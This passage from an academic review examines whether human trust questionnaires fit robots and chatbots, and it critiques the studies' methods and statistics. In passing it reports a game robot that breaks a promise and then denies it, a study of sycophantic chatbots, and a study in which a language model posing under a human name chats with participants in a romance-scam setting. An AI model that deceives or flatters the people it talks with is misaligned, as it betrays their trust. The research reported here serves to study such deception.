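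Benevolence and purpose are the least well matched pair, as Lee and See acknowledge. They regard loyalty, benevolence and shared values as the most fundamental elements of trust between people, and all of these depend on the trusted party's intentions, which automation does not have. They offer two replies. One is that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, so the goodwill is the designers' rather than the machine's. The other is that people may attribute motives to machines anyway, especially to machines that speak, so the goodwill is something users believe the machine has.

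Neither reply shows that purpose is the same as benevolence. A gambler at a slot machine uses it as its designers intended, but has no reason to think that the machine or anyone behind it will act in the gambler's interest. Purpose supports trust only if the designers wanted something good for the user, and a questionnaire would need a separate question about that.

### Arguments for a difference

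Trust between people is also mutual, and Lee and See think this makes people respond differently to machines. Two colleagues each know that the other is forming an opinion of them, and they may behave well partly to earn a good one, but automation forms no opinion of the people who use it.

In an experiment from 2000 that Lee and See describe, Lewandowsky and colleagues compared how people hand over control to a machine and to a person. Some participants running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller. Others could hand it to what they thought was a second operator but was in fact the same controller. Participants who believed that others saw them as less trustworthy were more likely to hand the pump to the supposed colleague, but this belief made no difference among those who knew the partner was a machine. Trust in the partner was also more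 closely related to the decision when the partner was a machine. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that operators feel solely responsible when they work with automation and share the responsibility when they work with a person.

The controller behaved identically in both conditions, so the difference must have come from what participants believed about it. However, the experiment concerns what leads people to delegate. Trust in machines and trust in people could have the same components even if other motives, such as worrying about one's reputation, affect only dealings with people.

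Madhavan and Wiegmann argued in a 2007 review that trust in machines has different foundations from trust in people. As Hopko and Mehta (2021) summarise the argument in *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, trust in people rests on their integrity, ability and benevolence, but technology has no intentions because it follows scripts and algorithms written for a particular use. Hopko and Mehta add that users can generally assume a safety-critical system is there to help them, so they need less evidence that it will not exploit them. Perceived capability then becomes the main basis for trust.

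That assumption is reasonable for an autopilot, but less so for a shopping assistant whose owner earns more when customers spend more. Even where it holds, goodwill may still matter to trust. Nearly all airline passengers believe the pilot wants to land safely, so this belief explains almost none of the differences in how much they trust pilots. But a passenger who began to doubt it would trust the pilot much less. Similarly, goodwill could look unimportant in studies of automation only because everyone takes it for granted.

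A second reason for a difference, according to Hopko and Mehta, is that many technologies are nothing like a person. But people do personify machines, and they tend to trust human-like ones more than others with the same capacities, at least until the likeness becomes unsettling. Hopko and Mehta left highly human-like technology out of their review of brain studies for this reason. If they are right, evidence from autopilots and alarms may not apply well to a robot with a face and a voice.

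### Comparing the words people use

In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) pointed out that researchers had borrowed ideas about trust between people without testing whether those ideas applied to machines. They set out to test this by studying vocabulary.

Seven graduate students in linguistics or English added to a list of words taken from dictionaries, thesauri and earlier questionnaires, and helped remove the unsuitable ones, which left 96. Then 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Some considered trust in general, others trust between people, and others trust in automated systems. "Trustworthy", "loyalty" and "reliability" were among the five words most related to trust in all three cases. "Honesty" was in the top five for trust in general and trust between people, but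 not for trust in automated systems, where the other two words were "honor" and "familiarity".

In the last study, 30 people each compared 30 of the words in pairs, 435 in all, and rated how similar the words in each pair were. Each participant again thought about only one kind of trust. Jian and colleagues used the ratings to group the words, then compared the resulting word orders for the three kinds of trust. The order for trust in people correlated at .89 with the order for trust in machines, slightly higher than the correlation of either with trust in general (.84 for people and .88 for machines). Jian and colleagues concluded that people do not see trust differently in different types of relationship, and that findings about trust between people may apply to automation.

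This conclusion goes further than the data. On one screen in the last study, participants judged how similar "love" and "sneaky" are, under a heading about trust between people and automated systems. They could answer from the meanings of the words, without believing that any machine is sneaky or loves anyone. "Cheat" is close in meaning to "steal" whether one is thinking of a person or a cash machine. The correlation could therefore be as high as .89 even if love and loyalty played no part in anyone's trust in a machine. The participants were also thinking about automated systems in general rather than a particular one.

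Jian and colleagues turned the groups of words into 12 statements about "the system", including that it is deceptive, has integrity, is reliable and is familiar. This became the most widely used questionnaire of its kind. More than a fifth of the 173 experimental papers that Razin and Feigh reviewed used it. None of the statements is directly about competence, which was the main basis for trust among Muir's operators. "Competence" and "predictability" were among the original 96 words but not the final 30.

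Both HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) and Razin and Feigh criticise the scale because its statements seem to follow the word groups for trust between people instead of those for machines. If so, the standard measure of trust in automation would actually measure trust in people. But the cause may be a labelling mistake. Jian and colleagues write that "fidelity" stood alone in the groups for people and went with "loyalty" in the groups for machines, while their two diagrams show the reverse. If the diagrams' captions were swapped, the scale does follow the groups for machines. Even then, it would have another weakness, because participants rated only single words and the HRI Scale Database reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the finished statements.

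Jian and colleagues also treated distrust as the opposite of trust, because the two sets of ratings in their study correlated at about −.95 for both people and machines. However, the ratings for distrust of people were less extreme than those for trust in people, a gap that did not appear for machines. Jian and colleagues suggest that people may find it unpleasant to think about distrusting others.

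Later evidence is mixed on whether trust and distrust are opposites. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, then fill in a trust questionnaire whose designers had proposed a single factor. The answers fitted two factors better, one for trust and one for distrust. Scharowski and colleagues argue that trust and distrust are therefore separate, but favourable and unfavourable statements often fall into separate factors whatever the topic. This may also have happened with the predictability items for couples.

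### Human-like and system-like beliefs

In 2015 Lankton, McKnight and Tripp compared the two approaches. They matched the familiar human-like beliefs about competence, benevolence and integrity with system-like beliefs about functionality, helpfulness and reliability, respectively. A machine does not need a mind to have the system-like qualities. A search engine, for example, can be helpful without wishing anyone well.

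*Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in an earlier study, which used a precursor of this questionnaire, could tell all six beliefs apart when they rated Facebook. Lankton and colleagues suggested that the better set of beliefs to use might depend on how human-like people find the technology. If so, robot researchers could choose a questionnaire based on the robot's appearance.

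Haresamudram and colleagues tested the idea with both sets of questions. They showed 785 people a three-minute video in which a woman plans a holiday with a travel assistant named Otto. Otto was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot and had one of four voices, ranging from basic text-to-speech to a real human voice. Viewers imagined themselves in the woman's place and rated Otto on the human-like and system-like beliefs.

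Scores for the two sets did not differ significantly in any of the eight combinations of body and voice, and all the medians were 5 or 6 out of 7. The more natural voices made Otto seem more human-like but did not raise human-like trust. Haresamudram and colleagues take this as support for the theory that people treat computers as social actors when the computers give social cues, such as speech.

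However, equal scores are weak evidence that two sets of questions measure the same thing. A class can average 70 per cent in both French and physics, even though the subjects are different. To find out whether the beliefs are distinct, researchers need to know whether the same people score high on both, and whether some events change one belief without changing the other. Otto also booked the holiday successfully in every video, so viewers had little reason to give it a low score on any question.

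One of the voices may have affected the two kinds of trust differently. Haresamudram and colleagues had distorted a human recording to sound robotic, and 32 of the 195 people who heard it complained that it was unclear, weird or unpleasant. With this voice included, system-like trust varied significantly between voices (p = .039), but human-like trust did not (p = .184). This could be because a bad voice makes an assistant seem less useful but no less honest. The evidence is slight, though, because no pair of voices differed significantly and the overall effect just missed significance without the distorted voice.

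### What the questionnaires have in common

Razin and Feigh compared the questionnaires themselves. In 173 experimental papers on automation, robots and computers, they found 62 different instruments for measuring trust. Nearly half had no evidence of reliability or validity beyond Cronbach's alpha, and many lacked even that. Razin and Feigh then looked for factors that recurred across 25 better-tested, multi-factor questionnaires.

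Three of the recurring factors resemble Mayer's ability, benevolence and integrity. Capability-based trust, which covers competence and reliability, appeared in 19 of the 25 questionnaires. Affective trust, the expectation that the other party will support one's goals, appeared in 15. Structural trust, the expectation that it will keep to laws, norms and agreements, appeared in nine. A 2011 review of scales for trust between people counted 58 uses of capability, 40 of affective trust and 22 of structural trust, which is the same order in similar proportions.

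General trust, measured by asking respondents directly whether they trust the system or find it trustworthy, also correlated with capability (.47), structural trust (.40) and affective trust (.37). These are average partial correlations, which control for the other factors in each study's model. They are some evidence against the view that trust in machines depends almost entirely on what the machines can do. Capability correlated more strongly than structural trust with people's intention to use the system (.33 compared with .12), though the structural trust figure comes from a single study.

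Razin and Feigh interpret these results as showing a common structure of trust that people have carried over from each other to machines. They also report that studies disagree widely, especially about capability and affective trust, and 15 of the 29 relationships they examined rest on a single source each.

The agreement between questionnaires is less impressive because many researchers borrowed items or whole factors from earlier instruments. Razin and Feigh say that the influence of Mayer and colleagues is hard to overstate. If 15 questionnaires contain a factor like benevolence, their writers may all have read the same theory. Some of the instruments also concern online shopping. One influential example had people rate the last internet seller they had dealt with, and a seller is a business run by people, who can have good or bad intentions.

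The affective factor is also broader than benevolence. Razin and Feigh include in it the beliefs that the other party has nothing to gain by cheating, that a system is helpful, and that its developers mean well. They warn against calling the factor benevolence because the word suggests that a machine can feel goodwill. On this definition, a person who trusts a delivery robot because theft would be bad for its owner's business has affective trust in it, though Baier would call that reliance. Some of the similarity between trust in people and trust in machines therefore comes from how broadly the factor is defined.

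"Affective" has another meaning in questionnaires that separate cognitive from emotional trust. Cognitive trust rests on evidence that a system works, and emotional trust on how the user feels about it. Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire of 2000, an early attempt to measure both, divided cognitive trust into understandability, technical competence and reliability, and emotional trust into faith and personal attachment. A test with 75 people produced five factors, but they didn't match the intended five, and those for competence and reliability were the weakest.

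The distinction has become more important with conversational AI, which people may like as company as well as find useful. Haresamudram and colleagues describe research on voice assistants in which human-like qualities increased trust only indirectly, by making an assistant more attractive socially or as a help with tasks. This attraction then strengthened emotional or cognitive trust. But being fond of a chatbot is different from believing that it means well. Someone who talks to one every night may be deeply attached to it and also sure that it cares about nobody. Razin and Feigh keep the two apart by treating warmth, liking and comfort as an "emotional response" that leads to trust. A questionnaire that adds attachment and perceived goodwill together would give this person a middling score, hiding both the strong attachment and the lack of perceived goodwill.

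Even questionnaires written for automation do not all measure the same thing. *Multilevel Confirmatory Factor Analysis Reveals Two Distinct Human–Automation Trust Constructs* compared the scale by Jian and colleagues with one that Chancey and colleagues had adapted from Madsen and Gregor's scale to fit Lee and See's framework. It found that the two scales measure distinct kinds of trust. Whether trust in machines resembles trust in people may therefore depend on which questionnaire is used to measure trust in machines.

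### Sorting words and judging robots

*Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes how the two researchers built a single questionnaire meant to work for people, robots and even animals. They expected trust to have two components, which they called capacity trust and personal trust, and had people place 62 words and phrases on a scale between the two. The ratings suggested four groups instead: capable, reliable, ethical and sincere.

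They then asked people to sort 32 of these terms, along with some unrelated ones, into five bins. Four bins were named after the expected groups, and the fifth was for everything else. For the best terms in each group, between 51 and 88 per cent of people chose the expected bin. The first version of the questionnaire was based on these results and had four terms for each group. Respondents rate how well a term such as "skilled" or "candid" describes the agent, or tick "Does Not Fit", which a later section covers.

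Benevolence was missing, although it is central in most theories of trust between people. The sorting task was unlikely to reveal it, because any fifth group would have had to go in the bin for leftovers. For a doctoral dissertation, Ullman ran a new study with 41 terms and deliberately included some about benevolence, such as "kind" and "looks out for others". This time, 92 people sorted the terms into between two and six bins, as they chose, and named the bins only afterwards.

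About three quarters of them used four or more bins, although fewer would have been less work. The five commonest names were "moral" (30 people), "competent" (29), "honest" (28), "dependable" (23) and "caring" (21), and another 20 people had a bin called "kind". Several kinds of statistical analysis also supported five groups. Two of them, reliable and competent, belong to performance trust, while ethical, transparent and benevolent belong to moral trust. The second version of the questionnaire has 20 items, four for each group. (The short paper about it meets only three of the 13 points on the checklist in HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust*, largely because most of the details are in the dissertation.)

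These studies are good evidence that people distinguish kindness from honesty when they think about trust. Participants could separate the benevolent terms as a group only because Ullman had included them, and the same caveat applies to Vaughn's benevolence factor. But many participants made a separate category for kindness without being told to.

However, the participants were sorting words, and in the earlier study Malle and Ullman had introduced the bins as types of person. Someone may regard kindness as a distinct part of trust and still think that a warehouse robot has none, or that it makes no sense to ask whether it does. To learn which parts of the concept people apply to a robot, researchers have to ask them about that robot.

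When people rate a particular agent, the five groups largely merge. Malle and Ullman report that scores on the different subscales often correlate above .50 and that analyses of the ratings usually find only two factors, performance and moral trust. They suggest that people may distinguish more components of trust in concept than they use when judging any particular agent. This seems to apply to human agents as well as robots, so the merging alone doesn't show a difference between the two. Someone who finds a robot or a colleague honest may tend to assume that they are also kind, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

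Another experiment in Ullman's dissertation provided such evidence. Participants received new information about just one of the five qualities in a robot or a person, and the effect differed across the subscales. Information about kindness changed benevolence ratings more than it changed other ratings, and more than information about qualities such as reliability or sincerity changed them. People can therefore apply the finer distinctions to a robot when they have a reason to. The experiment doesn't show that they do so unprompted, because reading that a robot did something kind gives participants both the idea of kindness and the word for it. It also doesn't show whether people would entrust more to a robot they rate as kinder.

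## How have dyadic trust scales been adapted for robots?

Malle and Ullman wrote their questionnaire with robots in mind, but rewording a scale about a person is quicker. Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, surveyed 33 experiments on trust in robots from 2018 and 2019 and found that most relied on questionnaires. Some researchers used validated scales, among which Law and Scheutz list the Dyadic Trust Scale (DTS), while others wrote their own questions. But a scale is validated only for the kinds of respondent and referent it has been tested with, so evidence that the DTS works for couples doesn't show that it works for robots.

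### The steps of an adaptation

Researchers first change whom a questionnaire statement refers to, replacing "my partner" with "the robot" or the robot's name. The rest of the statement can often stay the same.

Some statements assume a relationship that the respondent doesn't have with the person or robot being rated, so the researcher has to reword or drop them. This problem also comes up without robots. *"What you say and how you say it" matters*, an experiment on smartphone messaging, adapted the trust scale by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna for a chat partner called Mark or Sophie. The researchers removed the predictability items as too intimate and toned down 18 items on faith and dependability. They kept a statement about letting Mark or Sophie take part in activities that "other partners find too threatening", which makes little sense in a chat. For a robot, the predictability items would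 probably be the easiest to keep, so which statements must be dropped depends on who or what is being rated as well as on the scale.

Researchers must also decide what answers to offer. The DTS has seven options, ranging from disagreement to agreement. The German version in *The Trust Game for Couples (TGC)* has four, and the Turkish version in *Trust in relationships* runs from "never" to "always". *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) combined agreement with frequency for a robot. "Strongly disagree" meant that the robot would behave as described 0–20 per cent of the time, and "agree" meant 61–80 per cent. This makes sense for a statement about reliability but would work badly for one about honesty, because few people would agree that a colleague who tells the truth 70 per cent of the time is honest.

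The last step is to test the new version, since rewording can change which items load on the same factor. The 18 items about Mark or Sophie fitted a single factor, although faith and dependability are separate factors in the original. Translation alone can have a similar effect. The Turkish DTS lost item 6, about lack of consideration, because its loading was low, and the Chinese and Polish versions also lost items (see the first section).

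Scales made for robots also need some adapting. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two in a study where people talked with a robot, keeping only 12 items from one and nine from the other. One scale asks what percentage of the time the robot was reliable. The other, written for industrial robots, includes a statement about feeling uneasy at the way the robot moved. Both adapted scales were highly reliable (alphas of .89 and .95).

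### The eight statements with a robot in them

It is easy to put "the robot" into the eight DTS statements, but some of them then mean something different.

The statements about honesty and sincere promises change least. A robot can say things that are true or false, and Echo, the robot in the Yale game, did make a promise. But a statement can be wrong without being dishonest, as when a weather forecast misses rain. A player might rate Echo's sincerity low only because it broke the promise, without having any view on whether Echo had meant it.

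Fairness also applies well to a game, where both players can keep or break the same rules, but it is less clear what it would mean for a robot vacuum cleaner to treat its owner fairly.

The statement about counting on the partner's help becomes more about performance when the partner is a robot. Doubts about a spouse's help are usually about willingness, because most spouses are able to help with everyday things, whereas doubts about a robot's help are more likely to be about ability. Echo's players had little evidence of its willingness or ability to help them, because Echo was their opponent.

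Two statements are about trust in general. Complete trust in a spouse may involve money, secrets and children, while complete trust in a robot may involve only the one task the respondent has seen it do. A robot's owner might think of a flat battery when reading the statement that there are times when the partner cannot be trusted.

The two statements about selfishness and lack of consideration are reverse-scored, and they can also give opposite benevolence scores for the same belief about robots. Suppose a respondent is sure that robots have no interests and no feelings for anyone. This person strongly disagrees that the robot mainly cares about its own welfare and ticks 1, which is reversed to 7, the highest possible score for benevolence. The same person strongly agrees that the robot shows too little consideration and ticks 7, which is reversed to 1, the lowest. The average is 4, the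 same as for someone who has no opinion.

A researcher could avoid this by dropping both statements, as the Polish adaptation did for other reasons. But the scale would then have almost no statements left about benevolence, which is one of the two parts of Larzelere and Huston's definition of trust.

### Statements about managers

Robot researchers have also adapted Mayer and Davis's 1999 workplace questionnaire, which measures employees' beliefs about the ability, benevolence and integrity of top management. Its statements need less rewording than those written for couples, because employees may hardly know the managers they are rating.

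In *Trusting Robocop*, Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019) used it for a security robot. They showed 200 people a two-minute video in which the robot checks three men's badges at a checkpoint. It lets two through but refuses the third, who looks confused and comes closer to scan his badge again. The robot gives a final warning, then drives him off with a high-intensity strobe light. Gallimore and colleagues designed the scene to leave it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault.

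The six ability items had an alpha of .95, the five benevolence items .90 and the six integrity items .76. All three pass the usual threshold of .70, but the average correlations between items, calculated with the formula in the first section, vary more than the alphas. They are about .76 for ability, about .64 for benevolence and only about .35 for integrity, which means people who agreed with one statement about the robot's integrity often disagreed with another.

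One reason may be that integrity combines qualities that are easier to separate in a robot than in a manager. The original items cover consistent behaviour, good values, justice and fairness. Inconsistency in a manager suggests a lack of principle, but a robot can be perfectly consistent because its program is simple. Integrity scores also did not differ between men and women, although the other two scores did. Gallimore and colleagues suggest that this is because people need more time and evidence to judge integrity than a short video can give.

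Rewording can also change whom the goodwill is for. In Mayer's model, benevolence is goodwill toward the truster. The viewers in Gallimore and colleagues' study only watched the robot, and the example item given is "The robot is very concerned about others' welfare." This is a sensible question about a guard, but it measures goodwill toward other people. Someone can think a guard dog is devoted to its owner but unfriendly to everyone else. The average benevolence ratings were low, 2.62 out of 7 among men and 3.11 among women, as one might expect after the strobe light.

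Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, made more extensive changes and printed all the resulting items. Their participants searched a series of buildings in a simulation. A robot entered each building first and advised them whether to put on protective gear. Gurney and colleagues extended the ability scale to 13 items, more than half of them about the robot's camera, microphone and chemical sensor. They cut the integrity scale from six items to three, removing the items on justice and fairness because they seemed irrelevant and another because it implied that the robot would share its plans.

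Five items measure benevolence, including "The robot is concerned about my welfare." Gurney and colleagues removed a statement about management going out of its way to help, because the robot's helpfulness was fixed. They replaced it with "The robot understands my goals in the mission." The new item fits the robot better, but it is partly about competence, since someone can understand a person's goals without wanting them to succeed, as a swindler does.

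The benevolence ratings also depended on how well the participants themselves performed. The robot's advice followed a script, so differences in results among participants with the same version of the robot came only from their own decisions. In one study of 199 people, Gurney and colleagues found that those who made more correct decisions rated the robot as more benevolent and as having more integrity, even after controlling for the version of the robot and how often people followed its advice. Each additional correct decision out of 24 was associated with a rise of about 0.13 in benevolence on the seven-point scale. People who survive a mission may feel that the robot looked after them. They might feel the same about a human adviser, but the study did not test this.

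All these items concern trustworthiness. To measure trust itself, as Mayer and colleagues define it, researchers have to ask what people would be willing to do. Gallimore and colleagues took Mayer's four-item measure of trust, reworded it for the robot and added six items. One of the resulting ten items is "I would rely on the robot without hesitation." Lyons and Guznov had used the same ten items and found that people who expect automation to be nearly perfect trusted machines more.

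The ten items had an alpha of .96 in the security-robot study. They avoid most of the difficulties with honesty and goodwill, because a person can be willing to rely on a robot whatever they think about its motives. For the same reason, they can't show whether that willingness is trust in Baier's sense. Men averaged 3.39 and women 3.89, both below the midpoint of 4, though both groups rated the robot's ability above the midpoint (4.30 and 4.73). Apparently many viewers thought the robot was good at its job but did not want to depend on it.

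### The robot that broke a promise

In their Yale experiment, Sebo and colleagues applied the DTS directly to a robot. They used all eight statements but did not print the reworded versions, and they reported neither an alpha nor a factor analysis for them.

The study had a two-by-two design. Echo either claimed to have hit the wrong button, which presented the broken promise as a failure of competence, or cheered, which presented it as a failure of integrity. It then apologized or issued a denial. The 82 players later received three power-ups of their own and could use each one to freeze Echo's ship or blast the asteroids on the screen for points. Blasting was worth about 90 points on average and freezing about 58, so players who froze Echo's ship usually gave up points.

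| What Echo said | Players | Mean DTS score (1–7) | Froze Echo's ship at first opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong button, then apology | 21 | 3.54 | 14.3% |
| Wrong button, then denial | 21 | 2.73 | 28.6% |
| Cheer, then apology | 20 | 2.88 | 30.0% |
| Cheer, then denial | 20 | about 3.17 | 60.0% |

The paper shows the last DTS mean only in a chart, but the other published figures imply a value of about 3.17.

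The effect of an apology depended on what Echo had said first. After the supposed mistake, players who heard an apology gave scores 0.81 higher than those who heard a denial. After the cheer, players who heard an apology gave scores about 0.3 lower. This interaction was statistically significant (F = 4.64, p = .035) but small, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in scores.

Only two pairs of groups differed significantly. Players who heard the mistake and the apology trusted Echo more than those who heard the mistake and a denial (p = .007) and more than those who heard the cheer and an apology (p = .042). A strict correction for the six possible comparisons among the four groups would lower the threshold from .05 to about .008, and the second difference would no longer be significant.

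Sebo and colleagues point out that the interaction runs in the same direction as in Kim's accountant study, where people forgave a failure of competence more readily after an apology and a failure of integrity more readily after a denial. For Echo, however, the advantage of denial after the cheer was not significant. No one in the Yale study played against a person, so the similarity comes from comparing two experiments with different tasks. Kim's participants judged an old accusation, while Echo's players experienced the offence themselves and, in one group, heard the robot deny what it had just celebrated.

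Echo also broke its promise to every group, and players filled in the DTS only once, at the end. The experiment can therefore show that some responses left players more trusting than other responses did, but not how much trust Echo lost or regained. All four means are below the midpoint of 4, which could be because the broken promise lowered trust or because people would give any small robot they had just met about a 3.

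Players who gave Echo lower DTS scores tended to believe more strongly that it had lied (r = −.56, or about 31 per cent of the variation), as one would hope with a scale largely about honesty. But players seem to have used "lied" loosely. Those who heard Echo cheer and then truthfully apologise for breaking its promise rated it 6.50 out of 7 on average for having lied, compared with 5.05 among those who heard it cheer and then falsely deny everything. Perhaps the apology reminded people of the promise, or perhaps some who heard the denial believed that the game had malfunctioned.

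Players who froze Echo's ship at the first opportunity also gave lower scores, 2.70 compared with 3.27 (r = −.29). This difference accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in scores, which fits the finding in the first section that the group that retaliated most did not give significantly lower scores. Law and Scheutz count the choice of power-up as an objective measure of trust because they think it shows whether a player expects Echo to break the agreement again. But it could equally show anger, and several players wrote that they had wanted to get back at Echo. If freezing the ship mostly expresses anger, its weak correlation with the DTS is not evidence against the scale.

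Apologies also made Echo seem warmer than denials did on a separate questionnaire (5.50 versus 4.67 out of 9), and this effect did not depend on the cheer or the supposed mistake. The DTS showed a different pattern, which suggests that it measured more than how much players liked the robot.

Some of the differences in DTS scores may have come from the players themselves. Twenty of the 82 agreed that they had promised Echo not to freeze its ship, and many of them had said so aloud during the game. Eighteen of these 20 never froze it, even after Echo had broken its own promise. The 20 gave higher DTS scores than the other players, though they might have felt especially betrayed. Sebo and colleagues suggest that they were generally trusting people. This general readiness to trust, which the DTS is not meant to measure, may be hard to separate from dyadic trust when people have known their partner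 for only a few minutes.

### A robot in a support group

Birmingham, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Can I Trust You?*, had people answer the same questions about a robot and about other people. They recruited 81 university students who described themselves as stressed and put them in 27 groups of three. Each group sat around a table with a Nao, a humanoid robot about 57 centimetres tall, and talked about academic stress for 20 minutes. The robot began with harmless questions, such as what the students liked about school, and later asked what would happen if they failed. It also made disclosures, including "Sometimes I worry I am inadequate for this school." A hidden operator controlled where it looked and when it spoke.

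Each student filled in a 30-item battery about the robot and about each of the other two students, both before and after the session. It consisted of the DTS, two parts of the Specific Interpersonal Trust Scale and six new questions on ability, benevolence and integrity. Birmingham and colleagues combined the answers into a single score from −3 to 3.

Average trust in the other students rose by about 0.65 and trust in the robot by about 0.50. Both increases were highly significant, but the difference between them was not (p = .14). The paper's confidence intervals are not centred on these averages. The interval for the students, 0.24 to 0.73, is centred on 0.49, and the one for the robot, 0.43 to 0.77, is centred on 0.60, so the two may have been swapped. Even if they were, both are too wide. The published t-values, standard deviations and sample sizes imply intervals of about 0.47 to 0.72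 for the students and 0.34 to 0.62 for the robot.

The increase doesn't show that the robot built trust, because the study had no comparison groups with a human mediator or with no mediator. Students who spend 20 minutes talking about their worries might well come to trust each other anyway. The paper describes the participants as strangers but did not measure how well they already knew each other.

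Birmingham and colleagues analysed all 30 items in their battery together, and only eight came from the dyadic trust scale (DTS). They report that the DTS had a single factor, "validating it as an appropriate general measure of trust". But a dominant factor in the whole battery doesn't show how the eight DTS items perform on their own when people answer them about a robot.

Birmingham and colleagues removed ten of the 81 students for leaving the surveys incomplete or answering the reverse-scored questions inconsistently. That left 71, fewer than three respondents per item, which is a small sample for this purpose. Removing the ten also raised the correlations between items, as the paper acknowledges, and so allowed more items to load on the factor. Some of the ten may have been careless. But the items that loaded poorly in the Polish DTS were also reverse-scored, and a person who finds a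 robot neither selfish nor considerate could easily give answers that look inconsistent. If that happened here, the researchers removed some of the people for whom the adaptation worked worst.

Over the session, the main factor's eigenvalue, a measure of how much of the variation in the answers it accounts for, rose from 17.03 to 22.87 for the robot and fell from 24.60 to 17.48 for the other students. Birmingham and colleagues suggest that students came to see their trust in the robot as more unified and their trust in each other as less so. That is plausible, since they had learned much more about each other than about the robot. Fatigue could also have contributed to the rise for the robot, because the students gave 90 ratings before the session and another 90 after it, and tired people tend to give similar answers to different questions. Fatigue alone would not explain why the factor weakened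 for the other students.

Birmingham and colleagues discarded two items that did not fit the scale, noting that both involved ability. One asked whether the respondent would trust the robot for a lift to the airport, and answers to it barely correlated with answers to the other items. When people answer this item about a friend, they are judging kindness and punctuality, but when they answer it about a robot half a metre tall, they are judging whether it can drive. Discarding the items made the scale more uniform but removed some of the few statements that would have shown whether people distinguish a robot's ability from its goodwill.

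The robot's script also complicated the honesty items. A Nao is not a student and presumably does not worry about being inadequate for the school, so a respondent who took these items literally would have had good reason to give a low rating. Trust in the robot still rose, so perhaps the students treated its disclosures as a way of starting a conversation.

Before the session, trust in the robot correlated with negative attitudes towards robots in general (r = −.37). People who have not yet met a robot can answer dyadic questions about it only from what they think of robots or people in general, so the scale cannot at that point be measuring dyadic trust in the sense Larzelere and Huston intended.

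### Adaptations for children

Children need simpler statements. Van Straten, Kühne and colleagues (2020), in *Closeness, trust, and perceived social support in child-robot relationship formation*, adapted four DTS items for Dutch children aged 7 to 11. They kept Larzelere and Huston's definition of trust, avoided negative statements, which younger children find hard to rate, and consulted primary school teachers about the wording. Each item begins with "I feel that" to make clear that it is about the child's impression, not a fact. Children chose one of five answers, illustrated by bars of increasing height. The researchers did not use smiley faces, which might have suggested that some answers were better than others.

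The final items are that the child can trust Nao, that Nao can keep one of the child's secrets, that Nao is honest, and that Nao is trustworthy. The first and last mean nearly the same thing. None of the original eight statements mentioned secrets. Selfishness, consideration and fairness no longer appear. Help has moved to a separate scale of social support, where children rate whether Nao would be willing to help them if they were in trouble. This keeps the trust and support scales distinct, as the researchers wanted, but the trust scale now has little that directly measures benevolence, which is part of its definition of trust.

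The researchers tested the scales on 87 children, who each spent about eight minutes with the robot. The four trust items fitted a single factor, with loadings from .49 to .81 and an alpha of .86. Trust correlated at .73 with closeness and .67 with social support, but a model that treated the three as separate factors fitted the answers well. Trust was higher among more agreeable children (r = .47) and lower among more fearful ones (r = −.28).

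This is better evidence for an adapted scale than either adult study, because van Straten and colleagues tested and printed the reworded items. The main weakness is that nearly all the children gave high scores. The average was 4.60 out of 5, which leaves very little room to show that a child trusts one robot more than another. The researchers mention that children may give the answers they think adults want, and that the robot's novelty may wear off.

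The honesty item averaged 4.68, although the children had just played a guessing game in which the robot told them untrue things, such as that it loved to eat fries, and corrected each one after the child guessed. Children who understood the rules had no reason to call this dishonest. The high rating suggests that they judged the robot by the rules of the game and not just by whether its statements were true, but children who rated everything highly would have given the same answer.

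When the researchers asked the same children to explain in their own words why they trusted the robot, the children mentioned both its personal and its technological qualities. The four items cover only the personal qualities, and van Straten and colleagues suggest measuring technological trust separately.

In another experiment, van Straten and co-workers studied 144 children aged 8 and 9. Those who learned that a robot lacks human capacities such as emotion and self-consciousness trusted it less than a control group did but felt just as close to it. So this information can lower children's trust in a robot without making them feel less close to it, even though trust and closeness are highly correlated. The result also suggests that some of a child's trust in a robot depends on thinking of it as more human than it is.

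*Children's Reciprocity and Relationship Formation With a Robot Across Age* asked 147 children aged 5 to 12 how close they felt to a robot, how much they trusted it and how much support they felt it gave them. The children also played a bargaining game with the robot and with another child, and reciprocated in much the same way with both. The survey asked only about the robot, so it cannot show whether the children trusted it as much as they trusted the other child. The youngest children were below the age for which van Straten and colleagues had tested their own statements. Those researchers had hesitated to recommend the statements for younger children, who might find the idea of trust too abstract.

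### Chatbots and AI companions

The DTS is still used, mainly for couples. The recent Polish and Chinese versions both measure trust in human partners, although *Adapting the dyadic trust scale for the Chinese context* suggests that the Chinese version could be useful in designing technology that people trust. Researchers studying conversational AI have tended to use other questionnaires.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) used two five-item scales, one for cognitive trust in the chatbot's reliability and competence and one for affective trust. It defines affective trust as the emotional bond or confidence that users feel towards the chatbot, which leaves out whether they think it means well. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used the second version of Malle and Ullman's questionnaire, which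 scores moral and performance trust separately. Participants also rated how far the chatbot made them feel understood, accepted and cared for, but the paper counted this as responsiveness, not trust. Feeling cared for is close to what the questionnaire's benevolence items measure, so the distinction between responsiveness and trust is partly a matter of labelling.

The closest recent equivalent to a DTS study is *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), which studied the use of AI in romance scams. Participants exchanged messages with a human partner and with a large language model, then rated both on parts of the Specific Interpersonal Trust Scale, one of the questionnaires in the support-group battery. The researchers inserted each partner's name into the statements, and the language model had a human name, such as Jairam.

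The statements hardly needed rewording for this design, because the wording has to suit whoever the respondent thinks the partner is, and the study deceived participants about the AI. One statement is about keeping promises, and another is about being certain that the partner would turn up to a planned meeting. The second makes no sense for a language model, which cannot turn up anywhere, but anyone who took Jairam for a person could answer it without difficulty.

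## Do people think questions about honesty and goodwill apply to a robot?

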